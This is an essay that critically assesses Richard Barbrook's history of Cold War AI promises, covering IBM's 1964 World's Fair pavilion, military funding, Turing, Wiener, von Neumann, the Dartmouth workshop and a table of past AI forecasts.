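# Richard Barbrook on Cold War Promises of Thinking Machines and the Claim That AI Is Always Imminent

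## Barbrook's argument and the IBM pavilion at the 1964 World's Fair

Richard Barbrook is an English political theorist at the University of Westminster. In 1995 he and Andy Cameron wrote "The Californian Ideology", an essay on the free-market politics behind *Wired* magazine's enthusiasm for the internet. Barbrook's *Imaginary Futures* (2007) is a history of two predictions, artificial intelligence (AI) and the "information society", both of which he traces to the United States during the Cold War. He had published a shorter version of the argument about AI, *New York Prophecies* (2004), in the magazine *Mute*.

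Barbrook's thesis is that "the present is continually changing, but the imaginary future is always the same." The book starts from a family photograph. In June 1964, when he was seven, Barbrook visited the New York World's Fair with his parents and sister. His father was on his way to spend a year at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on an exchange scheme funded by US intelligence services. Four decades later, in London, Barbrook noticed that he was being offered the same future he had seen at the Fair. The Cold War had ended and East Asia had industrialised, yet AI and the information society were, he wrote, "still only a couple of decades away".

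### The terms of the argument

Barbrook uses *imaginary future* to mean a promised technological future that gives present-day machines their meaning and hides what people use them for now. People who believe in it judge a computer by what a later model might do. Barbrook took the idea from the historian Eric Hobsbawm, who wrote about "invented traditions", recent customs that pass for ancient ones. The rulers of Victorian Britain ran the most modern economy in the world but liked to present it in medieval Gothic style. In Barbrook's account, Cold War America used images of the future instead. In a 2004 abstract, he says both practices make temporary social relations look like products of another historical moment.

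The rest of the vocabulary comes from Karl Marx or builds on him. The *use value* of a product is what it does for the people who use it. In the 2004 essay Barbrook adds *exhibition value*, meaning what a machine symbolises when someone puts it on public display. His example is the Great Exhibition of 1851 in London, where visitors admired silk dresses that bore no trace of the sweatshops where workers had sewn them. Unlike dresses in a shop, these did not even have prices, so only their symbolic meaning remained. The matching passages of the book use the word "iconography" for the same idea. *Technological fetishism* extends Marx's argument that people in a market economy mistake relations between the people who make goods for relations between the goods themselves. It means treating a machine as an independent agent and forgetting the people who build, program and run it.

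### A machine in two time frames

The Fair opened in Flushing Meadows, Queens, on 22 April 1964 and drew more than 51 million visitors. IBM, by then the dominant computer manufacturer, had just launched the System/360, a range of compatible mainframes, and Barbrook reports that the company had staked its future on the project. IBM's history of the event, *The 1964-65 New York World's Fair*, describes a pavilion of a little over an acre, with an egg-shaped theatre above a grove of 45 steel trees. About 500 people at a time sat on the "People Wall", a grandstand that hydraulic machinery lifted into the theatre for a twelve-minute show by the designers Charles and Ray Eames. Below, computers read handwritten dates and translated Russian into English.

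In Barbrook's account, the pavilion persuades visitors in stages. The visitor first sees a real computer do something modest but impressive, such as recognising a numeral. The show then likens the computer's methods to human thinking, which leads the visitor to conclude that the grey box is an early version of a mind and that every faster model brings the mind nearer. The computer now exists "in two time frames at once", as a product for sale and as the prototype of a sentient machine. Barbrook calls the System/360 "Version 1.0 of Robby the Robot", after the obedient android in the 1956 film *Forbidden Planet*. The effect is political, because while the visitor thinks about the prototype, nobody asks who is buying the product or what for.

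### Military contracts

Barbrook's answer to those questions begins with the armed forces. Rockets, nuclear reactors and mainframes were the main attractions of the 1964 Fair, and the state had paid for all of them as weapons or parts of weapons. IBM's 701 of 1952 was called the "Defense Calculator", and Barbrook says that only the military and its suppliers bought it. *The machine that built IBM* (2026), a blog history of the project, supports the nickname but describes it as the name used inside the company, and reports that nineteen machines were built. According to Barbrook, IBM won the contract in 1953 for the computers of SAGE, an air-defence system that tracked Soviet aircraft, and the money allowed it to pioneer graphic displays and networked terminals. He adds that the US Air Force bought an IBM 704 to guide nuclear missiles and that the first order for a System/360 came from a maker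 of fighter planes.

IBM's pavilion showed none of this military work. Barbrook finds only one hint of it, in the choice of Russian as the language for the translating computer. IBM's own inventory of the pavilion supports him, listing exhibits from puppet theatres to a bar of electric typewriters but nothing military.

His claim that the Fair had to deny the "principal use value" of computers is weaker, because it confuses the machines' original purpose with their use by 1964. Barbrook's own evidence counts against it. IBM designed its CPC calculator so that a defence contractor could compute missile trajectories, but within a few years it was the company's best seller among businesses. A later model, the 1401, made up a quarter of all computers in the United States in 1961. He concedes that computing, unlike nuclear power and space travel, "successfully escaped from the Cold War". The historian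 Nathan Ensmenger (2010), in *The Cosa Nostra of the Data Processing Industry*, counts roughly 5,400 computers in the country at the start of the 1960s and more than 74,000 by 1970, after a decade of heavy corporate buying. A visitor who left the Fair believing that computers did calculations for businesses had therefore learned something true, though incomplete.

### Hidden work

The book's second answer concerns labour under *Fordism*, the economy of large corporations, assembly lines, managerial hierarchy and mass consumption named after Henry Ford. By the early 1950s, Barbrook argues, productivity in the office had fallen well behind productivity in the factory. A mainframe let a few engineers do the work of rooms full of tabulator operators, and it gave managers far more information about their own firms. Talk of thinking machines played down the labour of the people who designed, programmed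 and operated computers, because it credited the machine with the thinking. It could also distract clerks with robots in the distant future, so that they overlooked the machine that was about to take over their filing.

Kurt Vonnegut had already imagined a darker version in his 1952 novel *Player Piano*, in which a computer called EPICAC XIV runs the American economy. It sets output and prices, works out how many engineers and civil servants the country needs, and fixes the intelligence score that separates useful people from useless ones. Barbrook remarks that this nightmare was a daydream for business executives. He thinks IBM's achievement at the Fair was to make one promise to both employees and employers, which he summarizes as "workers would no longer need to work and employers would no longer need employees". Employees would have tireless robot servants, and employers would have factories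 whose workforce never went on strike.

Barbrook's reading is clever, but he cites no exhibit, script or advertisement for either half of the promise. It also fits poorly with the history of the period, since Americans in 1964 were openly arguing about computers and jobs. Ensmenger quotes a *Collier's* headline from the previous decade, "Can a Mechanical Brain Replace You?", and a warning in *Fortune* about "office robots". In October 1964, during the Fair's first year, Gilbert Burck's *Will the computer outwit man?* (1964) listed mass unemployment among the three main fears about computers. All these articles connected intelligent machines with the question of work, so the idea of such machines can hardly have been a reliable way to distract people from that question.

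There may also have been less job loss to hide than Barbrook suggests. Ensmenger finds that, except in a few occupations, companies generally introduced computers without displacing workers on a large scale, and that most of the resistance came from managers who saw their own authority at risk. This is consistent with Barbrook's point about managerial control, and perhaps strengthens it, but it somewhat weakens his claim that clerks were being distracted from the loss of their own jobs.

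### Suburbs that came and moon holidays that did not

Barbrook compares the 1964 Fair with the one New York held on the same site in 1939. The main attractions in 1939 were Democracity, a model of a city whose workers lived in satellite towns and drove to their jobs, and Futurama, a General Motors diorama of the United States twenty years in the future. Both showed a country of suburbs and private cars. Much of the country looked like that by 1964, so visitors had some reason to trust the new predictions. General Electric squeezed plasma with a giant magnet every six seconds and, in Barbrook's account, presented this as the first step towards fusion power so cheap that nobody would meter it. General Motors offered a ride that ended at a holiday resort on the moon. Neither prediction had come true twenty-five years later, when households still paid for metered electricity and no astronaut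 had walked on the moon since 1972.

Barbrook explains the difference through use value. Nearly everyone at the 1939 Fair had ridden in a car, so the symbol rested on something visitors knew from experience. Hardly anyone in 1964 had used a computer, and nobody outside the space programme had flown in a rocket, so exhibitors could attach any meaning they liked to them. He says the moon holidays lost credibility because they never came, whereas thinking machines lost it because computers did come and their owners could see how dumb they were. He was judging the personal computers of 2004 and 2007, and how well his point holds depends on what computers can do.

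The comparison is less clear-cut than Barbrook suggests. He notes in a footnote that Robert Moses, chief organiser of both Fairs, also led the rebuilding of New York around commuter roads, so Moses could help bring about the motorised future that he was promoting. Barbrook also compares the best forecast of 1939 with the worst of 1964. The 1939 Fair had its own mechanical man, Westinghouse's Electro, who talked and counted on his fingers but led to no household robots. The 1964 Fair had better forecasts in Bell's videophones and IBM's translation exhibit, which sent text down a telephone line to a computer in Kingston, New York, and received the translation in near real time, much as millions of people now use translation software.

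Instead of the imaginary future, Barbrook wanted as many people as possible to have computers as "tools for augmenting human intelligence and creativity". He thinks IBM had the beginnings of this in 1964 but did not want to see it. Like Ford's assembly lines for cars, IBM's new assembly lines for mainframes pointed towards cheap, mass-produced machines, which would let people at the bottom of a hierarchy answer back. Barbrook draws on Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded *cybernetics*, the theory of control and communication in animals and machines. Its central idea is *feedback*, which means using information about the results of one action to correct the next. In Barbrook's reading of Wiener, feedback inside an organisation works best when it flows in both directions, so a computer that only carries reports up and orders down loses most of its value.

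### What IBM told its visitors

Barbrook's argument depends on the pavilion having promised a thinking machine. He writes that the audience learned the mainframes on display were "in the process of acquiring consciousness". His direct evidence from IBM is an advertisement in the official guide, in which the company told visitors they would see computers use "your own everyday way of reasoning". He then cites a prediction that machines would match the brain's problem-solving within ten years, but that came from the economist Herbert Simon in 1960, not from IBM.

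Surviving descriptions of the show are more domestic. It was called *Think* and covered problems ranging from seating guests at a dinner party to planning a city, according to the Eames Foundation's *IBM Pavilion NY World's Fair*. Barbrook calls it "The Information Machine", which was IBM's name for the theatre; the Eames Office lists a film of that title, made for the 1958 Brussels World's Fair. The design magazine Disegno prints lines from *Think* about computer problems, philosophical problems and "homely ones", including the remark that "the steps in solving each are essentially the same". In a joint statement that IBM reproduces, the designers said they wanted to show that a computer's methods are "merely elaborations of simple, human-scale techniques which we all use daily".

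Barbrook did not invent the pavilion's likeness between computer and mind. One enthusiast's page on the Fair, *IBM Pavilion*, describes the show as a demonstration of how the human mind, "itself a computer", solved problems. But such a comparison can make the machine seem either as capable as a mind or as ordinary as a seating plan. The designers intended the second, since in the same statement they called the computer "less mysterious" than visitors might have thought. The ground-level exhibits fit this purpose. In one small theatre, a puppet Sherlock Holmes used binary logic to solve "The Case of the Elusive Train". Another puppet show followed the arrival of a small town's first computer. The Henry Ford's catalogue entry for its painted sign, *"Computer Day at Midvale" Panel Designed by the Eames Office*, credits the pavilion with an attempt to "humanize computers". Visitors who typed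 a postcard or wrote a date on a card for a computer to read were briefly using a tool in roughly the way Barbrook would have liked.

IBM had good commercial reasons to present the computer as an ordinary machine. The Saturday Evening Post's *You're Not Very Smart After All* (1950) already described IBM's president, Thomas J. Watson, as a man who "reassures us that machines won't replace mortal scientists". Ensmenger describes a sustained effort by IBM from the early 1950s to calm the public about "giant brains". The effort included *Desk Set* (1957), a comedy with Katharine Hepburn and Spencer Tracy that IBM partly sponsored. In the film, the computer malfunctions because of a misspelt island name and is fixed with a bobby pin.

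In *Machines Who Think*, the historian Pamela McCorduck relates that IBM's sales executives feared game-playing programs would scare customers away from buying the computers that ran them. They responded with a hard-sell campaign that pictured the computer as "nothing more than a quick moron". Wu Yi-Chieh, a researcher at National Chengchi University in Taiwan, quotes the passage in NCCU's *Human Ambivalence Toward AI*, along with McCorduck's report that shareholders had complained to the company's president about money wasted on games. Arthur Samuel, who wrote IBM's checkers program, recalled in *A.I. Where It Has Been and Where It Is Going* (1983), a talk on the history of the field, that the company disliked seeing an engineer play checkers on its time, so he did much of the work on his own time.

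IBM's research policy followed a similar course. *Developments in Artificial Intelligence*, the National Academies' history of American funding for the field, credits IBM researchers with important early work but says the company's interest then cooled. An internal report from about 1960 argued strongly against broad support for AI. Barbrook, citing the IBM historian Emerson Pugh, says that in 1961 the company announced AI as a priority for its new laboratories. Both accounts may be true, since firms sometimes announce things they don't plan to fund. But IBM's publicity mostly discouraged the idea of thinking machines. It would be excellent evidence for Barbrook if the company had instead loudly promised them while underfunding the research.

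IBM's people did make large promises about computers. Samuel told Burck in 1964 that in twenty years or so businessmen might discuss problems with a computer almost as they did with colleagues, but he scoffed at the idea that a machine would acquire a will of its own. Barbrook overlooks this distinction because he uses "artificial intelligence", "sentient" and "conscious" interchangeably. *Human-level machine intelligence*, meaning machines able to do essentially any intellectual task that people can do, need not involve consciousness. Samuel made a bold forecast about what computers would be able to do, but he did not promise a conscious robot like Robby the Robot.

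### Design or side effect

Barbrook often writes as though someone planned the concealment. He says IBM "copied this strategy" from university computer scientists and that advertising "had to hide horrific use values". He cites no design brief, memorandum or recollection from anyone who worked on the pavilion to support this. The aims that survive in writing are about selling and explaining. IBM says it wanted to increase demand from corporate clients and make the public more at ease with its products. Justus Nieland, in an essay on the designers of the period, quotes another aim, "to tell the story of modern information handling devices". A company with those aims would leave missiles out of a family attraction even if it had nothing to hide.

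Barbrook's theory does not require anyone to have planned the concealment, however. Marx thought that buying and selling made buyers forget the weavers without any conspiracy among merchants. So Barbrook needs only to show that the pavilion left out the army and the payroll clerk, and it did. *Desk Set* shows how reassurance can conceal workers. Ensmenger points out that the film mentions a second computer, in the payroll department, but never shows what became of the people who worked there. The audience forgets them because the machine is charming and a little stupid. The evidence about IBM fits this kind of concealment much better than concealment by prophecy.

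Predictions of thinking machines may also have helped researchers raise money. An essay in Technology's Stories on the booms in AI calls the field's early promises "rarely kept, and still absolutely essential to its funding". Scientists who needed grants had to promote future machines, while IBM already had a working machine to sell and customers who were nervous about more intelligent ones.

It is hard to know what impression visitors took away from the IBM pavilion. Barbrook asserts that the show about AI impressed them most of all, but the one critic he quotes on the pavilion, Ada Louise Huxtable, praised its architecture. His own clear memory of the Fair is of the giant rockets in the Space Park.

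## Turing, Wiener, von Neumann and Dartmouth: the origins of the promise

Barbrook says IBM borrowed the idea of the thinking machine from university computer scientists, who got it from mathematicians working on wartime and Cold War projects. In England, Alan Turing made artificial intelligence a scientific goal. Norbert Wiener built cybernetics out of research on anti-aircraft guns and then turned against the military. John von Neumann, a Hungarian-born mathematician at Princeton, developed a version of cybernetics that centred on thinking machines and was acceptable to the military. The economist Herbert Simon brought this version into management theory. Barbrook calls the outcome "cybernetics without Wiener". The publisher's summary of his book describes a "potentially subversive theory" that became a "military-friendly project".

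Barbrook's story is partly true, but several of these people held views quite different from the ones he attributes to them, and he leaves out the Dartmouth meeting that gave the field its name.

### Turing and the imitation game

In 1936 Turing described a "universal machine", an abstract device that could carry out any calculation for which someone could write instructions. He spent the war at Bletchley Park, where British codebreakers used machinery to read German messages, and afterwards designed a computer called the ACE. Barbrook calls him the first prophet of AI. In his account, Turing "defined human intelligence as what computers could do", which meant that calculating machines were already thinking.

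Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, dismissed the question "Can machines think?" as "too meaningless to deserve discussion" and replaced it with a game. An interrogator sends typed questions to an unseen man and woman and tries to work out which is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help. Turing then gives the man's part to a computer and asks whether the interrogator will be wrong as often as before. Because the players communicate only in type, their looks and voices can't influence the interrogator, who may ask about anything from chess problems to sonnets.

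Turing meant success in this *imitation game* as good evidence of thinking, not as a definition of it. He conceded that a machine might do something that deserved to be called thinking and still fail, because it thought so differently from a man. The surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had argued that no machine equals a brain until it can write a sonnet because of emotions it has felt. Turing replied that nobody can observe another person's feelings either, and that people rely instead on a "polite convention that everyone thinks". He allowed that consciousness was mysterious but doubted that anyone had to solve the mystery before deciding whether machines can think. Barbrook reports all this as a claim that passing the test would remove any substantial difference between "the two types of consciousness", but Turing made no such claim.

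Turing also did not equate thinking with calculating. He thought intelligence was a slight departure from "the completely disciplined behaviour involved in computation". In a 1947 lecture on the ACE, he argued that a machine that had to be infallible could not be intelligent, and that the goal should be a machine that could learn from experience. Barbrook says Turing believed that a chess-playing machine must be intelligent. But in the lecture, Turing thought it would probably be easy to make the ACE beat an average player, then added, "I would not consider such a victory very significant."

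Barbrook quotes from the same page of the lecture, where Turing hopes for "some real progress" with a few million digits of computer memory. Barbrook inserts "towards artificial intelligence" in square brackets and leaves out the rest of the sentence, in which Turing says this is especially likely in "some rather limited field such as the game of chess".

Barbrook also claims that Turing promised computers would acquire free will through a random-choice generator. In the 1951 radio talk that Barbrook cites, Turing said that a machine imitating a brain must *appear* to have free will, and that a device like a roulette wheel was one way to create that appearance. In the 1950 paper, he noted that people sometimes credited such machines with free will, "though I would not use this phrase myself".

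Barbrook's charge of technological fetishism is his weakest. He says Turing claimed that the programmers' labour disappeared once their program was running, but Turing wrote openly about this labour and estimated how much would be needed. He guessed that a program for the imitation game would need no more than about a billion binary digits. He wrote about a thousand a day himself, so sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job, "if nothing went into the waste-paper basket". He found this too slow and suggested writing a much simpler program, something like a child's mind, and teaching it. In his 1947 lecture he also described the ACE's future staff. "Masters" would write its instructions and "servants" would feed it cards, and in time the machine would take over both jobs, unless the masters protected themselves with "well chosen gibberish".

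Still, it is fair to call Turing a prophet. He admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his views, described two of his analogies as "recitations tending to produce belief", and defended publishing conjectures because they suggest research. In a talk from about 1951, he expected thinking machines to "outstrip our feeble powers" before long and eventually to take control.

The Americans who founded AI may not have got the prophecy from Turing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Turing* credits his argument with founding the AI programme of later decades. However, John McCarthy, the American mathematician who named the field, recalled in *Review of The Question of Artificial Intelligence by Bloomfield* (1989) that in about 1979 he asked the members of a historical panel who had read Turing's 1950 paper early in their work on AI, and none of them had. He thought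 the paper became well known only after an anthology reprinted it in 1956.

### Wiener's cybernetics

In 1946 a group of American scholars began the Macy conferences, which were intended to give the natural and social sciences a common language. Wiener, who taught at MIT, became their leading theorist. During the war he had worked on anti-aircraft gunnery, where a gunner must aim at where an aircraft will be when the shell arrives. A machine to help the gunner had to predict the aircraft's path and correct the prediction as new observations came in. Bynum, in *Norbert Wiener's Vision*, likewise traces cybernetics to this work. Wiener came to think that the same loop of information and correction explained purposeful behaviour in animals and societies.

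Barbrook gives the subtitle of Wiener's *Cybernetics* (1948) as "command and control in the animal and the machine", but the actual wording is "control and communication". The slip is small, but it makes the book sound more military, since "command and control" is the military's term for directing its forces. It also drops communication, on which Barbrook's own hopes for two-way feedback depend.

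Barbrook is right about Wiener's politics. In his autobiography, quoted in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2017), Wiener described deciding to move from "the greatest secrecy" to "the greatest publicity" about the dangers of the new machines. He had already written in *Cybernetics* that contributors to the science were in an uncomfortable moral position. In the same passage, which appears in Radical Notes' *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*, he complained that trade union officials were unprepared for questions about "the very existence of labor". In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, he predicted "an abrupt and final cessation" of demand for purely repetitive factory work. Barbrook quotes another line from that book, in which Wiener compares the automatic machine to a slave and warns that anyone who competes with slave labour must accept a slave's conditions.

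Barbrook then presents Wiener as denouncing artificial intelligence, but Wiener's own writing fits that account less well. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, began by attacking the popular belief that machines cannot be original. His example was a checkers program that reviewed the record of past games, changed the weight it gave to each feature of a position, and could beat its programmer after ten to twenty hours of play and training. Wiener worried that such machines work faster than people can follow. A factory programmed to make as many bottles as possible might bankrupt its owner with unsold stock before he learned that he should have stopped it six months earlier.

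Wiener applied the same reasoning to nuclear war. Nobody could train a machine on real nuclear wars, so its programmers would have to use war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points "at the cost of every interest we have at heart". Wiener also saw a paradox in slavery, since an owner wants a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but more of one means less of the other.

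Barbrook thinks talk of intelligent machines diverts attention from what computers do now, while Wiener thought the computers of 1960 already had enough originality to be dangerous. In *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964), Wiener linked control to power, and linked the evaluation of human purposes to ethics. Barbrook quotes Wiener's warning in the book that the future will not be "a comfortable hammock" with robot slaves in attendance. The warning is about people giving up their responsibilities, and it becomes more pressing if the robots are clever.

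Wiener also predicted developments a couple of decades away. According to an old newspaper report on the website Afflictor, he estimated that the tools of the automatic factory would need "10 or 20 years to come into their own", or less if war with Russia came. In 1960 he passed on his friends' estimate of 10 to 25 years for a machine that played master chess, but declined to endorse it. Barbrook treats that interval as a mark of Cold War ideology. If a leading opponent of the arms race used it as well, the habit must have had some source besides the wish to make military research look harmless.

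### Von Neumann's part

Von Neumann worked on the atomic bomb and early computers, helped found game theory, and, according to Barbrook, favoured a first strike on the Soviet Union. Barbrook claims that von Neumann displaced Wiener as the founder of cybernetics by rebuilding the theory around artificial intelligence.

The link between brains and computers came from Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, who in 1943 described an idealised neuron that fires only when the number of active inputs reaches a threshold and no inhibiting input is active. With two inputs, the neuron computes "and" if the threshold is two, because both inputs must be active, and "or" if the threshold is one. A network of these neurons can therefore evaluate logical statements, just as a network of electrical switches can. Barbrook writes that the two men had decided consciousness "must be synonymous with calculation",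 which is a much stronger claim than that networks of neurons can compute logic. He adds that von Neumann concluded a computer would begin to think once it had roughly as many valves as the brain has neurons.

Barbrook's evidence for the takeover is thin. He cites von Neumann's own works on automata, but nobody who regarded von Neumann as the founder of cybernetics. In print, at least, von Neumann gave Wiener the credit. In *Cybernetics or control and communication in the animal and the machine*, a review of Wiener's book, von Neumann (1949) noted that Wiener had coined the word and hoped it would have many future uses. Barbrook also says that von Neumann defined the new computer science departments' mission as programming computers to use language and to learn. His footnote for that passage cites two papers by Marvin Minsky, a younger mathematician who became one of AI's founders. Minsky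 told McCarthy that neither Wiener nor von Neumann had influenced him, because he disagreed with both.

McCarthy thought programming separated the founders of AI from the previous generation. He recalled that Wiener, McCulloch and, to his surprise, von Neumann all thought intelligence depended on building the right machine, whereas the founders of AI meant to write programs for general-purpose computers. Turing, too, called his problem "mainly one of programming", although Barbrook says he expected better hardware to lead to AI in the end. Even the link between von Neumann and AI through games is loose. Barbrook sees von Neumann's ideas at work in game-playing computers, but Wiener pointed out that the checkers programs owed little to von Neumann's game theory, which assumes perfect opponents and works best for something like tic-tac-toe.

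Barbrook says the "airbrushing" of Wiener was complete by the late 1950s. Wiener may well have lost influence over what the government funded, but he kept his reputation. *Science* printed his warnings in 1960, and a biographical note in his book *The Human Use of Human Beings* records that he received the National Medal of Science in 1964, the year the World's Fair opened.

### Simon and the automatic corporation

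The last step in Barbrook's genealogy is better supported, because Simon researched AI for the US Air Force during the 1950s while also applying systems theory to business. In Barbrook's reading, Simon saw a company and a computer as the same kind of thing, a hierarchy that processes information and carries out orders from above. On this view, managing people resembles writing software, and a good enough computer could replace the clerks, the technicians and eventually most of the managers. This gave corporations a use for cybernetics that did not involve Wiener's warnings about unemployment.

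Barbrook adds that Simon was updating Turing, whose model for the intelligent computer had been the British civil service. A trace of this model appears in the 1947 lecture, where Turing describes one set of instructions as taking orders from another and reporting back. He then weakens the comparison with masters and servants by remarking that a computer has far more masters than servants, so the masters have to share them.

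### The meeting Barbrook leaves out

In the summer of 1956, Simon and Claude Shannon took part in the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence, a workshop at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire that is usually considered the start of the field. Barbrook calls Shannon, a Bell engineer, von Neumann's "American sidekick", but his chapters on AI mention neither the workshop nor McCarthy, who organised it, and his index has no entry for either.

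In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) proposed a two-month study by ten men. They conjectured that every aspect of intelligence, including learning, could in principle be described precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They wanted machines to use language, form concepts, solve problems that only people could solve, and improve themselves. They expected "a significant advance" on at least one of these from one summer's work. They wrote that existing computers might be too slow and have too little memory, but that the main obstacle was that nobody knew how to write programs that made full use of them.

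McCarthy taught mathematics at Dartmouth, Minsky was a junior fellow at Harvard, and Shannon worked at Bell Telephone Laboratories. The fourth author, Nathaniel Rochester, managed information research at IBM and had helped to design the 701, the "Defense Calculator" that Barbrook uses to show how far the company depended on the military. Rochester would have strengthened Barbrook's argument, because he connects IBM, a computer built for defence and the founding document of AI far more directly than anything in the pavilion does.

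The Dartmouth workshop's funding supports Barbrook's argument less, since it came from a private charity, the Rockefeller Foundation. McCarthy puts the grant at $7,500. According to *Dartmouth workshop*, a history of the event, the foundation's Robert Morison had been unsure about funding such a visionary project.

McCarthy's explanation of the name is the best evidence for Barbrook's pattern, but Barbrook does not use it. McCarthy wrote that one reason he invented the term "artificial intelligence" was "to escape association with 'cybernetics'". He thought cybernetics put too much weight on analogue feedback, and he did not want to have to either accept Wiener as a guru or argue with him. So the field did begin with a deliberate step away from Wiener. But McCarthy was writing about thirty years later, and he does not mention Wiener's politics or pleasing the armed forces. Wiener must also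 have been a major figure in 1955 for a young mathematician to choose a name to avoid him.

Some of the others at Dartmouth were not eager to break with cybernetics. Many of them balked at the new term "artificial intelligence", according to Pamela McCorduck's history, which *The Relentlessness and Multiple Lives of AI* quotes. *Intelligence is not Artificial* describes the workshop as a reaction against cybernetics, driven mainly by Simon and his collaborator Allen Newell, but its list of participants includes McCulloch, the British cybernetician Ross Ashby and Wiener's wartime co-author Julian Bigelow. Neither Newell nor Simon signed the workshop proposal, which cites Pitts and McCulloch's work on networks of neurons as something to build on.

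Barbrook's division between a left-wing cybernetics and a right-wing AI does not fit McCarthy's background either. His father had been a labour organiser and then business manager of the *Daily Worker*, the American Communist Party's newspaper, according to the biographical memoir *John McCarthy (1927-2011)*. The division fits McCarthy's later career better. When Stanford students protested against the university's military ties in the late 1960s, his research depended on defence money, and he defended taking it.

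### Who paid, and why they stopped

The armed forces were already supporting related work in the 1950s. Newell worked at the RAND Corporation, which relied largely on Air Force contracts, and the Office of Naval Research funded the perceptron, an early learning machine. Much larger sums came from the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), a branch of the Defense Department. In 1963 it gave MIT about $2 million to start Project MAC, more than 250 times the Rockefeller grant for Dartmouth. Most of the project was about letting many users share one computer, but it also included Minsky's AI group.

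McCarthy credited this good fortune largely to the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider. Around 1960 Licklider, then on an Air Force advisory board, argued that the military was building large command and control systems without supporting the science behind them. ARPA offered to create and fund an office for that science if he would run it, and he took charge in 1962. The agency hardly consulted other scientists. McCarthy thought AI would have grown much more slowly if its founders had needed to persuade committees of physicists and biologists. Though he had no sympathy for this kind of history, he conceded a lot to Barbrook by describing the early growth of American AI as dependent on Cold War money and one official's judgement.

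The promise was not necessarily a cover story. Barbrook argues that the goal of AI let researchers feel innocent about guiding missiles and running war games. The Defense Department did not need this reassurance. It was funding research that Licklider had said would be useful, and it could withdraw the money if it changed its mind.

In the 1970s funding became harder to get, for different reasons in each country. In the United States the Mansfield Amendment, which Congress attached to the defence budget for 1970, barred the Defense Department from funding research that had no direct link to a military function. The rule applied to every science and was not a judgment on AI's results, but it reversed the incentive that Barbrook describes. At the World's Fair, promises about the distant future had drawn attention away from the military uses of computers. After 1970, AI researchers who wanted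 defence money had to show that their work had military uses.

The British cut was a judgement on results, and a civilian body asked for it. McCarthy explains in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that the head of the Science Research Council, the main funder of British university science, commissioned a survey of the field from the physicist James Lighthill to help the council decide on grant requests. Lighthill's survey was hostile, and one of the field's dry periods in Britain followed. The council plainly cared whether the machines worked, which it would not have done if the promise had served only to disguise something else.

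McCarthy debated Lighthill for BBC television and thought he had a powerful argument. He said that physicists had failed to master turbulence in a hundred years, so AI researchers shouldn't have to give up after twenty. Lighthill answered that the physicists should give up on turbulence. The BBC left the reply out of the broadcast, and McCarthy later wondered whether Lighthill had meant it.

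## Have thinking machines always been a couple of decades away?

According to Barbrook, AI was supposedly a couple of decades away in 1964 and still a couple of decades away in the mid-2000s. Between 1957 and 1970, several prominent researchers did make forecasts of roughly that length, which failed, but Turing had allowed fifty years. After the early 1970s, few experts said they expected human-level machines soon, and such forecasts became common again only in the 1990s, with a circle of futurists.

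### Three meanings of artificial intelligence

People use "artificial intelligence" to mean at least three things: success at a particular task (such as chess), human-level machine intelligence, and consciousness. A chess program can beat every human player and be useless at anything else, and a machine that could do every office job might still not be conscious. So pointing out that computers aren't conscious doesn't refute a forecast about chess.

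Barbrook tends to treat AI and consciousness as one thing, and this affects how he judges the forecasts. He writes that Simon, Minsky and their colleagues agreed that "the first fully conscious computers" were imminent. In support, he quotes Simon's 1960 prediction, which concerns the brain's "problem-solving and information-handling capabilities" and does not mention consciousness.

A talk Simon gave in 1957 shows why the distinction matters. He said that machines "that think, that learn, and that create" already existed. He predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and that machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind "in a visible future". Only the chess prediction has a clear test and a deadline. The first statement depends on what one means by thinking, and the third has no date to check it against.

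### The forecast horizon

The *forecast horizon* is the number of years between a forecast and the date it names:

h = D − t

If Barbrook is right, people always predict thinking machines about 20 years ahead, so the predicted date gets a year later every year. If a forecaster keeps to a fixed date, the remaining time shrinks instead. Someone who predicted in 2000 that thinking machines would arrive in 2030 had 30 years to wait, then 20 by 2010 and 4 by 2026.

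The best test of Barbrook's rule is a series of forecasts of the same thing by one person, such as those of the mathematician I. J. Good. His dates come from Muehlhauser (2016), a review of early AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy that traced many of them to their original sources. In 1959 Good guessed that a "really useful artificial brain" would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which meant 1979, with a range from about 1972 to 1989. In 1962 he named 1978, close to his first estimate. By 1970 he had moved the date to about 1994, give or take ten years. It had slipped 16 years in eight, twice as fast as Barbrook's rule requires.

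The table lists Good's forecasts with others from the period and one from the 2000s that Barbrook quotes. The wording of Turing's forecast comes from his 1950 paper. Simon's ten-year forecast from 1960 and Ray Kurzweil's forecast come from Barbrook, and the rest come from Muehlhauser.

| Made | Forecaster | Prediction | Horizon in years | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | Turing | Interrogators in the imitation game right no more than 70% of the time | About 50 | Met by 2025 |
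| 1957 | Simon | A computer will "be the world's chess champion" | 10 | A computer beat the champion in 1997 |
| 1959 | Good | "A really useful artificial brain" | 20 (13 to 30) | Missed |
| 1960 | Simon | Duplicating the brain's problem-solving "within the next decade" | 10 | Missed |
| 1960 | Simon | Machines capable of "any work that a man can do" | 20 | Missed |
| 1961 | Minsky | Machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" | "Within our lifetime" | Had not happened when Minsky died in 2016 |
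| 1962 | Good | A machine that sets off an explosion in science | 16 | Missed |
| 1965 | Good | An "ultraintelligent machine", "more probable than not" by 2000 | Up to 35 | Missed |
| 1967 | Minsky | The problem of AI "substantially solved" | "Within a generation" | Missed |
| 1970 | Good | An ultraintelligent machine, "c. 1994 ± 10" | 24 (14 to 34) | Missed |
| By 2007 | Kurzweil | Machine computation overtakes biological "in the 2020s", at least in hardware | 13 to 22, counted from 2007 | Deadline not yet reached |

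The table supports Barbrook for the years from 1959 to 1970. The dated forecasts put general intelligence 10 to 35 years away, and most put it close to 20. Another forecast came from an Air Force study group, which estimated in 1960 that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking on their own before 1980.

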